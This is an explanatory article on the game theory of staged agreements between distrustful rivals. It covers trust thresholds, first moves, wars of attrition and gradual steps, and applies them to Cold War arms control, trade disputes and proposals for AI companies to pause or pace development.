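# Credible first moves in staged agreements between rivals who distrust and cannot fully check each other

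## Why each side wants the other to go first

In a staged agreement, two sides act in steps, and each step depends on what the other side has done so far. When the two sides are rivals and no court can enforce the agreement, the order of the steps can decide whether it happens at all, because whoever starts gives something up before knowing whether the other will follow. Nuclear powers faced this problem throughout the Cold War, and it has come up again since 2023 in proposals to pause or limit the most capable AI systems. A *first move* here means a visible act of restraint that one side makes before the other has done its part.

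The standard description of the problem comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Each of two sides can hold back or advance, where advancing might mean deploying a missile or training a more powerful AI system. Four letters stand for what one side gets from each combination of choices, and the numbers are illustrative.

| | The other side holds back | The other side advances |
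|---|---|---|
| One side holds back | C = 3 | S = 0 |
| One side advances | T = 2 for a trustworthy side, 4 for an exploiter | R = 1 |

### Two games that differ in one number

When T is 4 for both sides, they face a *prisoner's dilemma*. A side that advances gets 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the other also advances. Each side therefore does better by advancing whatever the other does, so both advance and get 1 each, though they would have had 3 each if both had held back. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the game goes back to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In early 1950 they persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess against each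 other.

When T is 2, the sides are in an *assurance game*, often called the stag hunt after Rousseau's hunters, who can catch a stag only together but may each run off after a hare. A side that expects the other to hold back does best to hold back too (3 against 2), and a side that expects the other to advance does best to advance (1 against 0). Mutual restraint and mutual advance are therefore both equilibria, in which neither side gains by changing its choice alone.

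A *trustworthy type* is a side that prefers to hold back if the other does (C above T), while an *exploiter type* prefers to advance when the other holds back (T above C). The political scientist Robert Jervis described the difference in terms of motive in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). In the prisoner's dilemma, a side has both offensive and defensive reasons to advance, while in the stag hunt it has only defensive ones. A rival sees the same advance whichever motive is behind it.

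Officials have occasionally written such rankings down. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum on a railway to Seistan, near the Persian–Afghan border, where Russia might also build a line. The author thought Britain would gain a considerable defensive advantage if it built alone (T), would be much worse off if only Russia built (S), and would have wasted its money if both did (R). He concluded that Britain should build. He never mentioned the case in which neither country built (C), and Jervis notes that this omission strongly biased the analysis.

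### How much trust a first move needs

Let p be the probability a trustworthy side assigns to its rival being trustworthy too. Suppose first that both sides choose at the same moment and that a trustworthy rival will hold back. Holding back is then worth 3 with probability p and 0 otherwise, for an expected value of 3p. Advancing is worth 2 with probability p and 1 otherwise, for an expected value of 1 + p. Holding back is worth the risk when 3p is at least 1 + p, which means p is at least 1/2. This minimum is called the *trust threshold*, and its general formula is (R − S) / [(R − S) + (C − T)].

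Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, derive the same threshold in general form and add that each side's trust in the other must exceed it. Suppose everybody knows that side A is trustworthy, but A thinks there is only a 40 per cent chance that B is. A advances out of fear. B knows what A believes, so it expects the advance and advances too, even though it knows A is trustworthy. Even when both sides clear the threshold, mutual advance remains an equilibrium, so enough trust makes restraint possible but not certain.

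Suppose instead that one side moves first and the other sees the move before answering. A trustworthy rival that sees restraint has nothing left to fear and holds back, while a rival of either type advances if it sees an advance. The first mover therefore compares an expected 3p from restraint with a certain 1 from advancing, and the threshold falls to 1/3. The rival's doubts about the first mover no longer matter, because the rival responds to what it has seen. The first mover also loses the chance to advance against a rival that is holding back, which was worth 2 to it when each side chose without seeing the other's move. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that mutual advance also stops being an equilibrium once the first mover's trust is above the threshold.

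This assumes that the rival reads the move correctly. If the rival mistakes restraint for an advance with probability m and responds in kind, the first mover's side of the comparison falls to 3p(1 − m), and the threshold rises to 1 / [3(1 − m)]. With one misreading in ten, the threshold is 0.37. With one in three, it is back at 1/2, and moving openly first no longer has an advantage over choosing at the same time.

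A side with p = 0.4 and a clear line of sight should therefore go first if waiting means that nobody starts. It may still decline if it thinks the other side might start. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of that. A trustworthy side that sees the other start holds back in turn and gets 3 without having been at risk. Otherwise both advance and get 1. Waiting is then worth 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4, and going first is better only when p is above about 0.47. With a 25 per cent chance, the threshold returns to 1/2.

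That figure reflects two motives for waiting. Fear of exploitation accounts for the first 0.33. The other 0.13 or so comes from the hope that the rival will take the risk instead, which a side can have without being afraid. Good news about the rival may ease the fear but strengthen the hope, since it makes it more plausible that the rival will start by itself.

Jervis thought that the fear of being exploited, which depends on the size of S, contributed most to the problem. The arithmetic supports him. Raising S from 0 to 0.5 lowers the threshold from 1/2 to 1/3 when both sides choose at once, and from 1/3 to 1/5 when they move in turn. Small steps raise S by putting little at risk in each. Jervis argued that a state that can withstand being cheated can wait and see what the other does instead of advancing as a precaution. His example is the American dispute over a crash programme for the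 hydrogen bomb, which was in effect a disagreement about S. Opponents believed that the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters expected catastrophe if the Soviets got the weapon first.

### Reciprocal fear

Two sides may fight even when both want restraint. In the best-known example, from the economist Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), an armed householder goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would be glad if the burglar left, but each may shoot for fear that the other is about to, and each knows that the other may be reasoning this way. Schelling saw the same structure in two business partners who might each run off with the joint assets before the other does.

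His payoffs were 1, 0.5, 0 and −0.5. Doubling them and adding one gives 3, 2, 1 and 0, the payoffs of a trustworthy side in the table above. He then gave each side some probability, known to both, of attacking when it should not, whether through irrationality, accident or a preference the payoffs left out. If that probability is 20 per cent for each side, both still choose restraint. If it is 80 per cent for one side and 20 for the other, the steadier side attacks in self-defence, and its rival expects this and attacks too. If it is 80 per cent for both, the expected payoffs become those of a prisoner's dilemma. Restraint breaks down at 50 per cent, which matches the threshold of 1/2.

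Schelling asked whether small suspicions could feed on each other until they became large ones. In his model of calculating players, they do not. Either the basic risk is enough to make one side attack, or fear adds nothing to it. To produce a spiral, he had to add another factor, such as nerves that make a frightened person more likely to shoot, or a warning system that makes mistakes. A state that adjusts its warning system to miss fewer real attacks will react to more false alarms, which gives its rival a reason to do the same.

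That reassuring result depends on both sides knowing the same risks. *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* (Acharya and Ramsay 2013) drops this assumption. In its model, neither side knows for sure whether the situation is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, and each has its own slightly imprecise estimate. A side with a pessimistic enough estimate advances. A side with a somewhat more optimistic one advances too, because its rival's estimate may be pessimistic. The same reasoning extends to increasingly optimistic estimates, so every side advances, even when both are certain of each other's trustworthiness. In the paper's leading examples, the result requires a trust threshold above 1/2, so the payoffs used here are right at the boundary. Acharya and Ramsay offer the endless regress of doubts as a metaphor for the suspicions of real leaders, not as a literal description.

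Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, distinguish conflicts that fear sets off from conflicts that arise because a side is not afraid enough. The assurance game fits only where being left behind (S) is worse than racing (R). If a clash would be so ruinous that S is better than R, the sides are playing chicken, and each pushes forward because it expects the other to give way. Convincing such a rival that one means to hold back would invite it to advance. In their bargaining model, large losses from conflict lead to chicken, whereas small losses can lead to the stag hunt pattern when striking first brings a large advantage.

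### Promises, verification and enforcement

A rival's promise to follow if the other side starts does not solve the problem, because it doesn't change the rival's payoffs. Once the other side has held back, a trustworthy rival will keep the promise because it gets 3 from holding back and 2 from advancing, while an exploiter will break it because advancing gives it 4 instead of 3. The promise also doesn't help the other side tell the two types apart, because both gain from being believed. A trustworthy rival stands to go from 1 to 3 and an exploiter from 1 to 4, so the exploiter has, if anything, the stronger reason to promise.

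David Hume described this result in the eighteenth century with two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Each would gain from the other's help, but the farmer whose corn ripens later expects no help in return, so he doesn't help first, and both lose their harvests. Moving in turn lowered the threshold in the earlier case only because the rival might be trustworthy, so it does not help when the rival is known to be an exploiter.

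Talk can do more between two sides that both want restraint. Schelling thought that if the householder and the burglar could check each other's understanding, they might agree informally not to shoot and have no incentive to cheat, provided the basic risks were plain to both. In Baliga and Sjöström's 2004 model, where each side is unsure of its rival's costs of arming, talk raises the chance of cooperation. Acharya and Ramsay later found many situations in which talking beforehand does not rescue cooperation, but in their model the sides are unsure about the strategic situation they share. None of this gives an exploiter a reason to keep its word, so a rival needs something beyond words. One candidate is *costly signals*, acts that a trustworthy side is willing to take and an exploiter is not.

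*Verification* means finding out whether the other side is complying, and *enforcement* means penalizing a breach by more than the violator gains from it. An exploiter gains 1 by advancing against restraint, so a court able to impose a penalty larger than 1 would make it hold back. An inspector who only reports the breach leaves the exploiter with a payoff of 4. Rival states can have inspectors if they consent to them, but as Jervis observed, they have no institution that can make and enforce international law. He added that leaders cannot bind their successors, or even their own later selves. This is a particular problem for staged agreements, because a rival may be trustworthy when it signs and an exploiter by the time its turn comes.

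Such states can hope for a *self-enforcing agreement*, which each side keeps because it does better by keeping it than by breaking it. Two trustworthy sides have one as soon as each expects the other to hold back. Exploiters can have one if the exchange goes on long enough. Suppose that any breach ends restraint for good, and that after each round there is a probability d of another. Keeping the agreement brings 3 every round, while breaking it brings 4 once and 1 from then on. Each side then does at least as well by keeping the agreement if d is at least 1/3. John Nash made the underlying point in his comments on Flood and Dresher's experiment. Verification matters a great deal in repeated exchanges, because a side cannot respond to a breach it has not noticed. The calculation also fails if both sides know which round is the last.

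Models like these show what follows from assumed preferences and beliefs, and Schelling warned that a theory of rational conduct might prove "a good approximation of reality or a caricature". In a laboratory, researchers can set the payoffs and watch whether people respond as a model predicts. Yoder and Haynes (2020) did this in *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, partly because there was little empirical work on how states reassure each other. They found strong support for the direction of the predicted effects, with a reservation about how often people cooperated. Their participants, though, were not governments with national survival at stake. Historical cases do involve such governments, but nobody can rerun them with a different first move, and historians have to infer from archives what each side wanted and feared. If a model also lets researchers choose what each side believed,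 it can fit almost any course of events, so a historical case that fits the model is weak evidence for it.

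## Models of waiting for the other side to move

A side may delay because its rival might move first. The earlier example assumed a 20 per cent chance of this. In the models below, the chance depends on the rival's own reasons for waiting, and the rival is also weighing whether the other side will move first. Economists call such a contest a *war of attrition*. Each side loses something every day it holds out, and the first to give in leaves the prize to the other.

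### Holding out for better terms

Each side may wait because it wants the other to accept its preferred terms. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) models two states that must settle on one of two agreements before carrying it out. Both states prefer either agreement to none, but they disagree about which is better. Until one gives in, both bear the cost of having no agreement (R). They then enter a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each could gain more by cheating (T) than by cooperating (C) until the other notices. Fearon calls this delay the detection lag and assumes that once it ends, the cheated state never cooperates again.

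An agreement is then self-enforcing if the discount rate multiplied by the detection lag is no more than the natural logarithm of (T − R) / (T − C). With the exploiter's payoffs from the earlier table, the limit is about 1.1, which is the earlier condition that d be at least 1/3, written in terms of time. More patient states can tolerate longer lags. A state that discounts the future at 10 per cent a year would keep the agreement even if cheating went unnoticed for almost eleven years. At 50 per cent a year, the limit is a little over two years.

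Putting more weight on the future also makes an agreement harder to reach. A state that holds out for another year gives up a year of the less favourable agreement and bears the cost of having none. In return, it gets some chance that the other will give in, which would bring it the better terms for as long as the agreement lasts. Those terms are worth more to a state that cares more about the future. In the equilibria with delay, each state gives in at a rate that leaves the other indifferent between waiting and conceding. Suppose the two possible agreements divide a yearly benefit of 1 either 60–40 or 40–60, and having no agreement costs each state 0.2 a year. If the states don't settle at once, Fearon's formula gives an expected wait of 20 months at a discount rate of 10 per cent and more than eight years at 2 per cent. With splits of 80–20 and 20–80, the expected wait is seven and a half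 years even at 10 per cent.

The patient states wait longer but don't lose more by it. In the 60–40 case, waiting takes away a seventh of the discounted benefit at either rate, because a given delay matters less to states that discount less. However, Fearon's model leaves out the possibility that something goes badly wrong during the wait, in which case a longer wait could do more harm.

Fearon also concluded that two states have no reason to bargain seriously if both expect any agreement to collapse. Serious negotiations will therefore tend to occur where the parties think they can police a deal, and in those cases haggling over terms may look like the main obstacle. A historical record made up of such negotiations understates how often rivals don't try to negotiate because they doubt a deal could be enforced.

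The delay comes from disagreement over terms, so it can occur even when the states differ and face no common danger. But it depends on having only two possible agreements. Fearon acknowledged that states can usually divide an issue in many more ways, though each new offer may be difficult to make because leaders must build support for it at home. In his formula, the wait almost disappears when the two agreements are nearly the same.

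### When beliefs decide who concedes

Fearon's basic model assumes that each state knows the other's costs. *A theory of trade concessions* (Bac and Raff, 1997) studies two countries that do not know each other's preferences. Each government is either committed to a high tariff or flexible, meaning that it could cut the tariff. In each period, a flexible government decides whether to make a concession, which would reveal that it is flexible.

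A rival's failure to concede is also informative, though less so than a concession. Suppose a country thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that its rival is flexible, and that a flexible rival would concede in any given period with probability 1/2. After one period without a concession the estimate falls to 43 per cent, and after two to 27 per cent. As the estimate falls, a country that was waiting for its rival to go first has less and less reason to wait.

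Bac and Raff found that both countries cut their tariffs immediately if they are patient enough or trade little with each other. Otherwise, the outcome depends on their initial beliefs. If both are pessimistic, they again both concede immediately. If one is much more pessimistic than the other, it alone concedes immediately. Long disputes can arise when both are optimistic and impatient, because each has some reason to expect the other to give way.

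Pessimism has the opposite effect in the assurance game because the value of S is different. A flexible country in Bac and Raff's model gains by lowering its tariff even if its rival does not, so S is above R, as in chicken. It would prefer that only the rival concede, but once it stops expecting a concession, it has no reason to delay its own. In an arms race where a side that holds back alone is worse off than under mutual armament, expecting no concession from the rival gives that side no reason to move first.

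Patience also has the opposite effect from the one in Fearon's model, where it raises the value of getting better terms. A likely explanation is that patient countries can sustain lower tariffs between them, which makes a mutual cut worth more than a one-sided concession by the rival.

Bac and Raff set out to explain why settlements vary so much, and listed trade disputes going back to 1614 to show the range. France and Italy fought a tariff war from 1886 until Italy conceded alone in 1898. South Korea conceded at once in a 1986 dispute with the United States over films and television programmes. The list has no measure of what each government believed, so it can't be used to test whether beliefs explain the outcomes.

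### Stopping second in a dangerous race

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race that can end in disaster for both sides. It appeared after the heads of two AI companies said they would favour slowing down if their rivals did too. In the model, two identical firms advance a technology at the same speed, and each can stop but cannot restart. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. Until both firms stop, they face the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits, and this risk never falls as the technology advances.

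The model has a point beyond which neither firm would want to continue, even if its rival's technology stayed the same. A firm reaches this point when the percentage gain in profit from advancing a little further no longer exceeds the added chance of losing everything. For example, if advancing raises a firm's profits by 5 per cent a month, and the risk of disaster starts at 1 per cent a month and doubles every six months, the firm reaches this point after about 14 months.

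If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past this point in any equilibrium. A firm whose rival has just stopped there will stop too, since it no longer gains by continuing. Each firm can therefore stop, knowing that the other will immediately follow. Fudenberg and Koh note that the argument also works for more than two firms, because all the firms still racing see each one that stops.

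Neither firm accounts for the harm its progress does to the other, so both would have been better off stopping together earlier. When profits depend strongly on who is ahead, the firms can also stop at different times before the common limit, and the one that stops first ends up behind.

When detection is delayed, a firm that stops loses ground until its rival finds out, and it remains exposed to the disaster because the rival is still advancing. If detection is slow enough, there is an equilibrium in which both race until disaster strikes, although there are others in which they stop. If detection is faster, and under some conditions on how profits and risk develop, they always stop eventually. But each would rather stop second, because it can gain a lead by continuing until it learns that the other has stopped.

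This is again a war of attrition, and the speed of detection determines how long it lasts. A firm that outlasts its rival gains only the extra progress it makes during one detection lag, while every moment of joint delay harms both firms. Fudenberg and Koh show that when detection is fast, the expected distance by which the firms overshoot the stopping point shrinks roughly in proportion to the lag.

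### Three levels of trust

So far, each firm knows that the other will stop when that is sensible. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that either firm may be a type that never stops. This type is more extreme than an exploiter because it keeps racing even when that ruins it. A rational firm in the model is a trustworthy type.

In their numerical example, one unit of time is the average time until disaster if the race continues, and detection takes two units on average. The payoffs are measured in units of current profit. If both firms stop now, each gets 10 (C). A firm that keeps racing after its rival has stopped, and stops once it learns of this, gets 5.5 (T). Racing forever gives 1.2 (R), and stopping beside a rival that never stops gives 0.7 (S).

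If the firms have a common date for stopping, the trust threshold for simultaneous choices applies, which is about 9 per cent with these payoffs. Without a common date, a rational rival will follow only after it learns that the first firm has stopped, and this detection lag reduces the first mover's expected payoff from 10 to 3.2. The threshold for going first is therefore about 17 per cent. Unlike in the earlier table, an open first move needs more trust here than a simultaneous one.

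| Probability that the rival is rational | Possible outcomes for two rational firms |
|---|---|
| Below about 9% | Neither ever stops |
| About 9% to 17% | Both stop at once, or neither ever stops |
| Above about 17% | Both may stop at once, and the chance that neither ever stops has an upper limit that falls as trust rises |

At a probability of 50 per cent, the upper limit in the last row is about 4 per cent.

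Faster detection does not always help. In one example, a firm thinks there is about an 8 per cent chance that its rival is rational. If detection takes longer than 2.3 units of time on average, the two firms can agree to stop at once and each will keep to it, because it would lose too much by waiting for proof that the other has stopped. If detection takes between about 0.56 and 2.3 units, waiting loses each firm less, so each would let the other stop first. The agreed date then fails and neither ever stops. If detection takes less than about 0.56 units, a firm that stops first gets a response soon enough to justify the risk, and stopping becomes possible again.

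Better monitoring can thus eliminate a joint stop before it makes a first move attractive. It also cannot fully replace trust, because even with instant detection the example requires a probability of about 5 per cent. These thresholds are all low because, in the example, racing is very dangerous and stopping brings complete safety. If some danger remained after both firms stopped, the effect of risk could reverse. Fudenberg and Koh show that a higher but constant background risk would then prolong the race, because firms that already expect to lose everything have less to protect.

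The results about detection and trust apply to two identical firms. Each firm prefers a joint stop to a lead because they would share in any disaster, and the race has a definite limit because stopping is permanent. If firms could restart, threats to do so might keep both racing past that limit or persuade both to stop well before it.

### Pausing until safety catches up

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can race, pause or choose any speed in between, and can change speed at any time. Meanwhile, a safety level rises at a fixed rate below the firms' top speed. This level might stand for the state of research on controlling AI, or for how well institutions have prepared. There is a risk of disaster only when the more advanced firm is above the safety level. That risk stays the same or rises as the gap grows, and it continues during a pause.

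One model compares racing at full speed with a strategy called pacing. Under pacing, a firm that is behind races to catch up. The leader may race a little further, then pauses until either the safety level or its rival catches up. Once the firms and the safety level are even, both firms advance as fast as safety improves.

The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is, which Fudenberg and Koh summarise as a single hazard rate. Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety improves at half the top speed. Below a hazard of 0.5, both firms do better if both race than if both pace, and racing is an equilibrium while lasting joint pacing is not. Between 0.5 and 1, both prefer joint pacing, but each does best to race if it expects the other to, as in the assurance game. Above 1, a leader gains by slowing down for a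 while even if its rival never does, so joint racing is no longer an equilibrium.

In the middle range, the outcome depends on what the leader expects its rival to do, and the difference in payoffs can be small. In one example with a hazard of 0.9, a leader facing a determined racer gets a payoff of 0.3396 from slowing down and 0.3448 from racing, so it races for a gain of 1.5 per cent. If it expects its rival to join it in pacing once they are level, slowing down becomes worthwhile, but only if the leader is not too far above the safety level. Beyond a certain distance, it would lose so much growth and spend so long under threat while waiting for safety to catch up that it keeps racing.

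Higher risk, faster progress on safety and greater patience all favour pacing. The result for patience differs from Fearon's because these firms have no terms to argue about. Both can see the safety level and know how fast it rises, so they know how fast they may go. Rivals who disagreed about the safety level would first have to agree on an estimate, and a patient rival could hold out for the one that suited it.

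Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. In another version of the model, a firm deploys new technology only after a fixed lag, and until then its progress is hidden from its rival and affects neither its profits nor the risk. Firms that are supposed to be pacing can use the lag to build a hidden lead. At low risk, pacing fails however short the lag is, while at high risk it can survive any lag. In between, provided the risk never becomes too great, there is a longest lag that pacing can survive. This limit is shorter when a race is less dangerous, so each firm needs to know sooner that the other has started one. With the profit figures above and a constant hazard of 0.9, the limit is 0.61 units of time, or about 55 per cent of the average time to disaster in a race. With a hazard of 0.6, it is only about 0.09 units, or 5 per cent of the average time at that hazard.

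Shorter lags can only help in this model, whereas in *Racing to Ruin* they sometimes did harm. In *Racing to Ruin* the rival is waiting for proof of restraint, and faster news reduces what it loses by racing until the proof arrives. In this model both firms start out pacing, and earlier detection that one has begun to race reduces the lead it can gain. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside AI companies could shorten the lag. Racing would still be an equilibrium in this version, so disclosure makes restraint possible but does not ensure it.

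### One laboratory among several

Most of these models have two sides, but a company developing advanced AI has several competitors. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers three laboratories that each choose what share of their computing power to use to make models more capable. A laboratory that arrives sooner is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of all three.

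In Gan's model, racing laboratories will accept a further month of delay only if it reduces the hazard of catastrophe, added up over the whole period, by at least 8.3 percentage points. Under a common rule, the required reduction is only 0.25 points. Competition for the prize accounts for 7.5 points of the higher figure. Another 0.5 arises because each laboratory counts only a third of the hazard it adds, and the remaining 0.25 reflects its preference for earlier profits. In the main scenario, racing laboratories complete the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would extend the period to 69 months and lower the chance to 6 per cent.

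A laboratory that alone adopts the common rule's pace achieves much less. That pace uses only 0.06 per cent of computing power, so the laboratory would almost halt its research, yet its rivals would slow down only part of the way. The laboratory would also gain by speeding up again, so a voluntary pledge to keep to the slower pace would not be self-enforcing.

Rivals can respond to a small slowdown by speeding up. When one laboratory falls back, the others become more likely to win the prize. They then have more to lose in a catastrophe, but with three or more laboratories, each month of head start can also become more valuable in the contest between those still racing. Which effect is larger depends on the ratio of the prize to what a laboratory keeps even if it loses. With N laboratories, the others slow down if this ratio is above N(N − 2) and speed up if it is below. For two laboratories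 the threshold is zero, so the rival always slows down. For three it is 3, and for four it is 8. Gan's main scenario has three laboratories and a ratio of exactly 3, so a small slowdown by one has no effect on the others. A two-player model can therefore make a first move look more effective than it would be with more laboratories.

The figures for risk and timing illustrate a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan took several of them from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the competition so that the laboratories would use half their computing power for research. The result on unilateral restraint also depends on each laboratory choosing one constant share of computing power for research for the whole period. Rivals adjust to a laboratory that slows down, but no laboratory can make further restraint conditional on what the others do next.

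## Models of dividing an agreement into small steps

A side that won't trust its rival with a large concession may still trust it with a small one. *Gradualism* means dividing an exchange into steps so that little is at risk in each. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956), later a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, gives the classic account. Two parties agree that each will send a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Each would be tempted to keep its money once the other had paid, so neither pays first. If they split the million into many small payments, each can stop as soon as the other defaults, and neither has more than one payment at risk. A party that defaults then saves one small payment but ends the exchange.

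Schelling also recommended that rivals who distrust each other on a major issue practice by settling minor ones first, to show that both understand the long-term value of good faith. He suggested keeping a few small disputes open, because if only the ultimate issue remained, they might find no way to begin. A record of earlier bargains also lets a side propose a new one without looking too eager.

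### How later steps protect earlier ones

Suppose two exploiters, with the payoffs used so far (C = 3, T = 4, R = 1, S = 0), divide an agreement of size 1 into steps, and the payoffs from each step are proportional to its size. As before, a side that cheats gains 1 per unit of that step. If its rival then ends the agreement, the cheater loses 2 per unit on all the remaining steps, because it gets 1 instead of 3. If the whole agreement is a single step, both cheat because there are no remaining steps to lose.

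With ten equal steps, a side that cheats on the first gains 0.1 and gives up 1.8, but a side that cheats on the tenth gains 0.1 and gives up nothing, so both sides cheat there. At the ninth step, each side knows the other will cheat at the tenth regardless, so both cheat at the ninth too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier step, back to the first. This is the *last-step problem*, and adding more steps does not remove it. Schelling's Red Cross exchange has the same problem, unless the trust the parties build is worth something to them after the final payment.

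A series with no final step avoids the problem. Because the size of the agreement is fixed, the steps must shrink. Let each step be a fraction a of the one before, and let d be the weight a side gives to a payoff one step later compared with the same payoff now. A side that cheats on a step of size s gains s but gives up future payoffs worth 2s(ad + a²d² + …), which equals 2s × ad / (1 − ad). Complying is at least as good as cheating if ad is at least 1/3.

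When d is 0.9, a must be at least 0.37, so the first step can cover up to 63 per cent of the agreement. If it does, the next three steps cover 23, 9 and 3 per cent. Less patient sides need to go more slowly. When d is 0.5, the first step can cover only a third of the agreement. When d is below 1/3, no series of this kind works.

Steps smaller than necessary are safe, but they reduce what each side gains because more of the benefit comes late. With d at 0.9, the fastest self-enforcing series gives each side 94 per cent of what it would gain from completing the agreement at once. A series that starts with a step of 10 per cent, with each later step a tenth smaller than the one before, gives each side only 53 per cent.

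All of these figures are based on the assumption that a breach ends the agreement for good. But ending it also hurts the side that was cheated, and after a breach both sides would gain by starting again. A side that expects the agreement to restart has less to lose by cheating.

### Steps that neither side can take back

In *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, Lockwood and Thomas (2002) study two sides that can raise their level of cooperation but never lower it. One of their examples is disarmament, since complex weapons may be hard to rebuild once destroyed. Irreversibility prevents backsliding, but it also weakens punishment, because a cheated side can only refuse to go further and can't take back what it has already given. If both sides were supposed to cooperate fully at once, a cheater would lose nothing, because the other side would have no further cooperation to withhold. Cooperation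 therefore has to grow gradually.

Under the exploiters' payoffs, a side loses 1 for each unit of its own restraint and gains 3 for each unit of its rival's. With those values and d at 0.9, Lockwood and Thomas's formula again gives a first step of 63 per cent. Cooperation rises at every step and approaches the full level without reaching it. Each step's benefits last for ever in their model, but this doesn't allow larger steps, because a cheater also keeps for ever whatever its rival has given so far.

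The result is less favourable when each added unit of restraint hurts a side more than the last. In one of their examples, each unit of the rival's restraint adds 1 to a side's payoff, while the side's own restraint subtracts half its square, so the best common level is 1. With d at 0.8, the sides start at 0.4 and never get above 0.8. Near the best level, further mutual restraint brings almost no net gain, but a side that skips a step still avoids the full loss from taking it. The shortfall disappears only as the sides become extremely patient.

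Lockwood and Thomas also let the sides take turns. When the sides are very patient, they get almost the same payoffs by taking turns as by moving at the same time. Once they have divided an agreement into suitable steps, who starts matters much less than it would if they carried out the whole agreement in one step.

In many staged deals, each side contributes something different, such as dismantling by one and payment by the other. *A Solution to the Hold-Up Problem Involving Gradual Investment* (Pitchford and Snyder, 2004) models a seller whose investment is useful only to one buyer. Once the seller has invested, the buyer can refuse to pay, and no contract prevents this. If the seller invests in ever smaller instalments, the buyer pays for each one in order to get the next. Iran received frozen oil revenue in instalments under its interim nuclear deal of 2013, though that deal had a fixed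 term.

*Gradualism in Bargaining and Contribution Games* (Compte and Jehiel, 2004) gives a different reason for small steps. In its model, either side can walk out at any time, walking out is wasteful, and each concession increases what the other side would get by walking out. Suppose, for illustration, that two sides are dividing 100. A has offered B 40, B demands 60, and an arbitrator would split the difference for a fee of 4 from each. If A raises its offer to 50 at once, the arbitrator would award B 55, or 51 after the fee, so B does better by walking out. If A offers only 42, B would get 47 from arbitration and still prefers to settle at 50. Compte and Jehiel show that such fallbacks force concessions to be gradual. This limit on A's concessions applies even when A is certain what B wants, because it comes from B's improved alternative.

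### What can hold the last step together

Shrinking the steps until the last one hardly matters, a common reply to the last-step problem, fails if taken literally. A country reducing a force of 100 missiles along the fastest series would remove about 63, then 23, 9, 3 and 1, and would soon reach a last missile that it can't divide. If both sides know which step is last, the argument that works backwards from the end still applies, however small that step is.

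Shrinking steps reduce the outside help the agreement needs. The table shows the fastest series for d = 0.9, with everything after the fourth step combined into a fifth step.

| Step | Share of the agreement | Gain from cheating | Value of later steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.0% | 0.630 | 0.631 |
| 2 | 23.3% | 0.233 | 0.235 |
| 3 | 8.6% | 0.086 | 0.088 |
| 4 | 3.2% | 0.032 | 0.034 |
| 5 | 1.9% | 0.019 | 0 |

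Only the fifth step lacks protection. If a side that cheated on it would lose more than 0.019 in some other way, perhaps by spoiling a later trade deal, the fifth step holds and so do the four before it. The undivided agreement would need an outside loss of more than 1, about 50 times as much. However, such a loss deters cheating only if the rival would notice the breach, and a missing 2 per cent may be much harder to detect than a missing 63 per cent.

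Another reply is that the benefits of an agreement continue after the last step, so each side always has something to lose. This helps only if a breach would end those benefits. In Lockwood and Thomas's model it would not, so nothing deters a breach at the last step. If each side can withdraw its restraint, the exchange becomes the repeated game described earlier, in which exploiters comply when d is at least 1/3. The two sides could then carry out the whole agreement at once. The reply therefore works best where steps are easy to reverse, but such steps are also easier to undo in a sudden breakout.

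In some agreements, each side has more to lose by leaving as the agreement proceeds. Chisik (1998) models trade partners that specialise and invest in capital suited to each other's markets. These sunk costs increase what each would lose by defecting, so the partners start slowly and then sustain lower and lower tariffs. Destroying weapons does not by itself have this effect, but an arms agreement could if each side reorganised its forces or budget around the other's restraint.

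A gain that comes only at the end can protect the last step or prevent it, depending on whether a side's own cooperation helps bring about its gain. If completing the ten equal steps brings each exploiter a bonus, and cheating by either side prevents completion, any bonus above 0.1 is enough to deter cheating at the last step and at all the earlier ones. In an example by Lockwood and Thomas, each side's bonus instead depends only on what its rival does. Each side would get 1.5 per period if both completed their steps, including a bonus of 1 from the rival's completion. But completing its own steps doesn't bring a side any closer to that bonus, so neither ever finishes, and even very patient sides get no more than about 0.5.

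A shared prize may also fail to get an agreement started. In *Joint Projects without Commitment*, Admati and Perry (1991) model two partners who take turns contributing to a project that yields a benefit only when finished. Neither can recover past contributions, and they spread their contributions out partly because large ones cost disproportionately more. According to Lockwood and Thomas's summary of a central result, nobody contributes if neither partner would complete the project alone, even when it would be worthwhile for the two together. This result can disappear if the partners contribute at the same time, so the order of moves matters here.

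### Steps that come in large pieces

A commitment such as closing a country's only enrichment plant may not divide into useful parts. The exploiters' example suggests that the position of such a step matters as much as its size. With d at 0.9, a single piece of up to 63 per cent of the agreement is safe if it comes first and suitable smaller steps follow. If a piece that large is left until last, as when the hardest issue is postponed, no later steps protect it, and it would need an outside penalty of more than 0.63.

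Schelling suggested attaching conditions to preparatory acts when the main act can't be divided. His example was a man who wants to kick a dog. A modest penalty for each step towards the dog may be more credible than a large penalty for the kick. At the enrichment plant, the sides could treat removing fuel, disconnecting equipment and admitting inspectors as separate steps.

Schelling added that the response to a breach must be divisible too. If the only response is to end the whole agreement, a side can fall slightly short at every step, because its rival would not give up everything over a small shortfall. For foreign aid, he proposed answering each small misuse of funds with a small cut.

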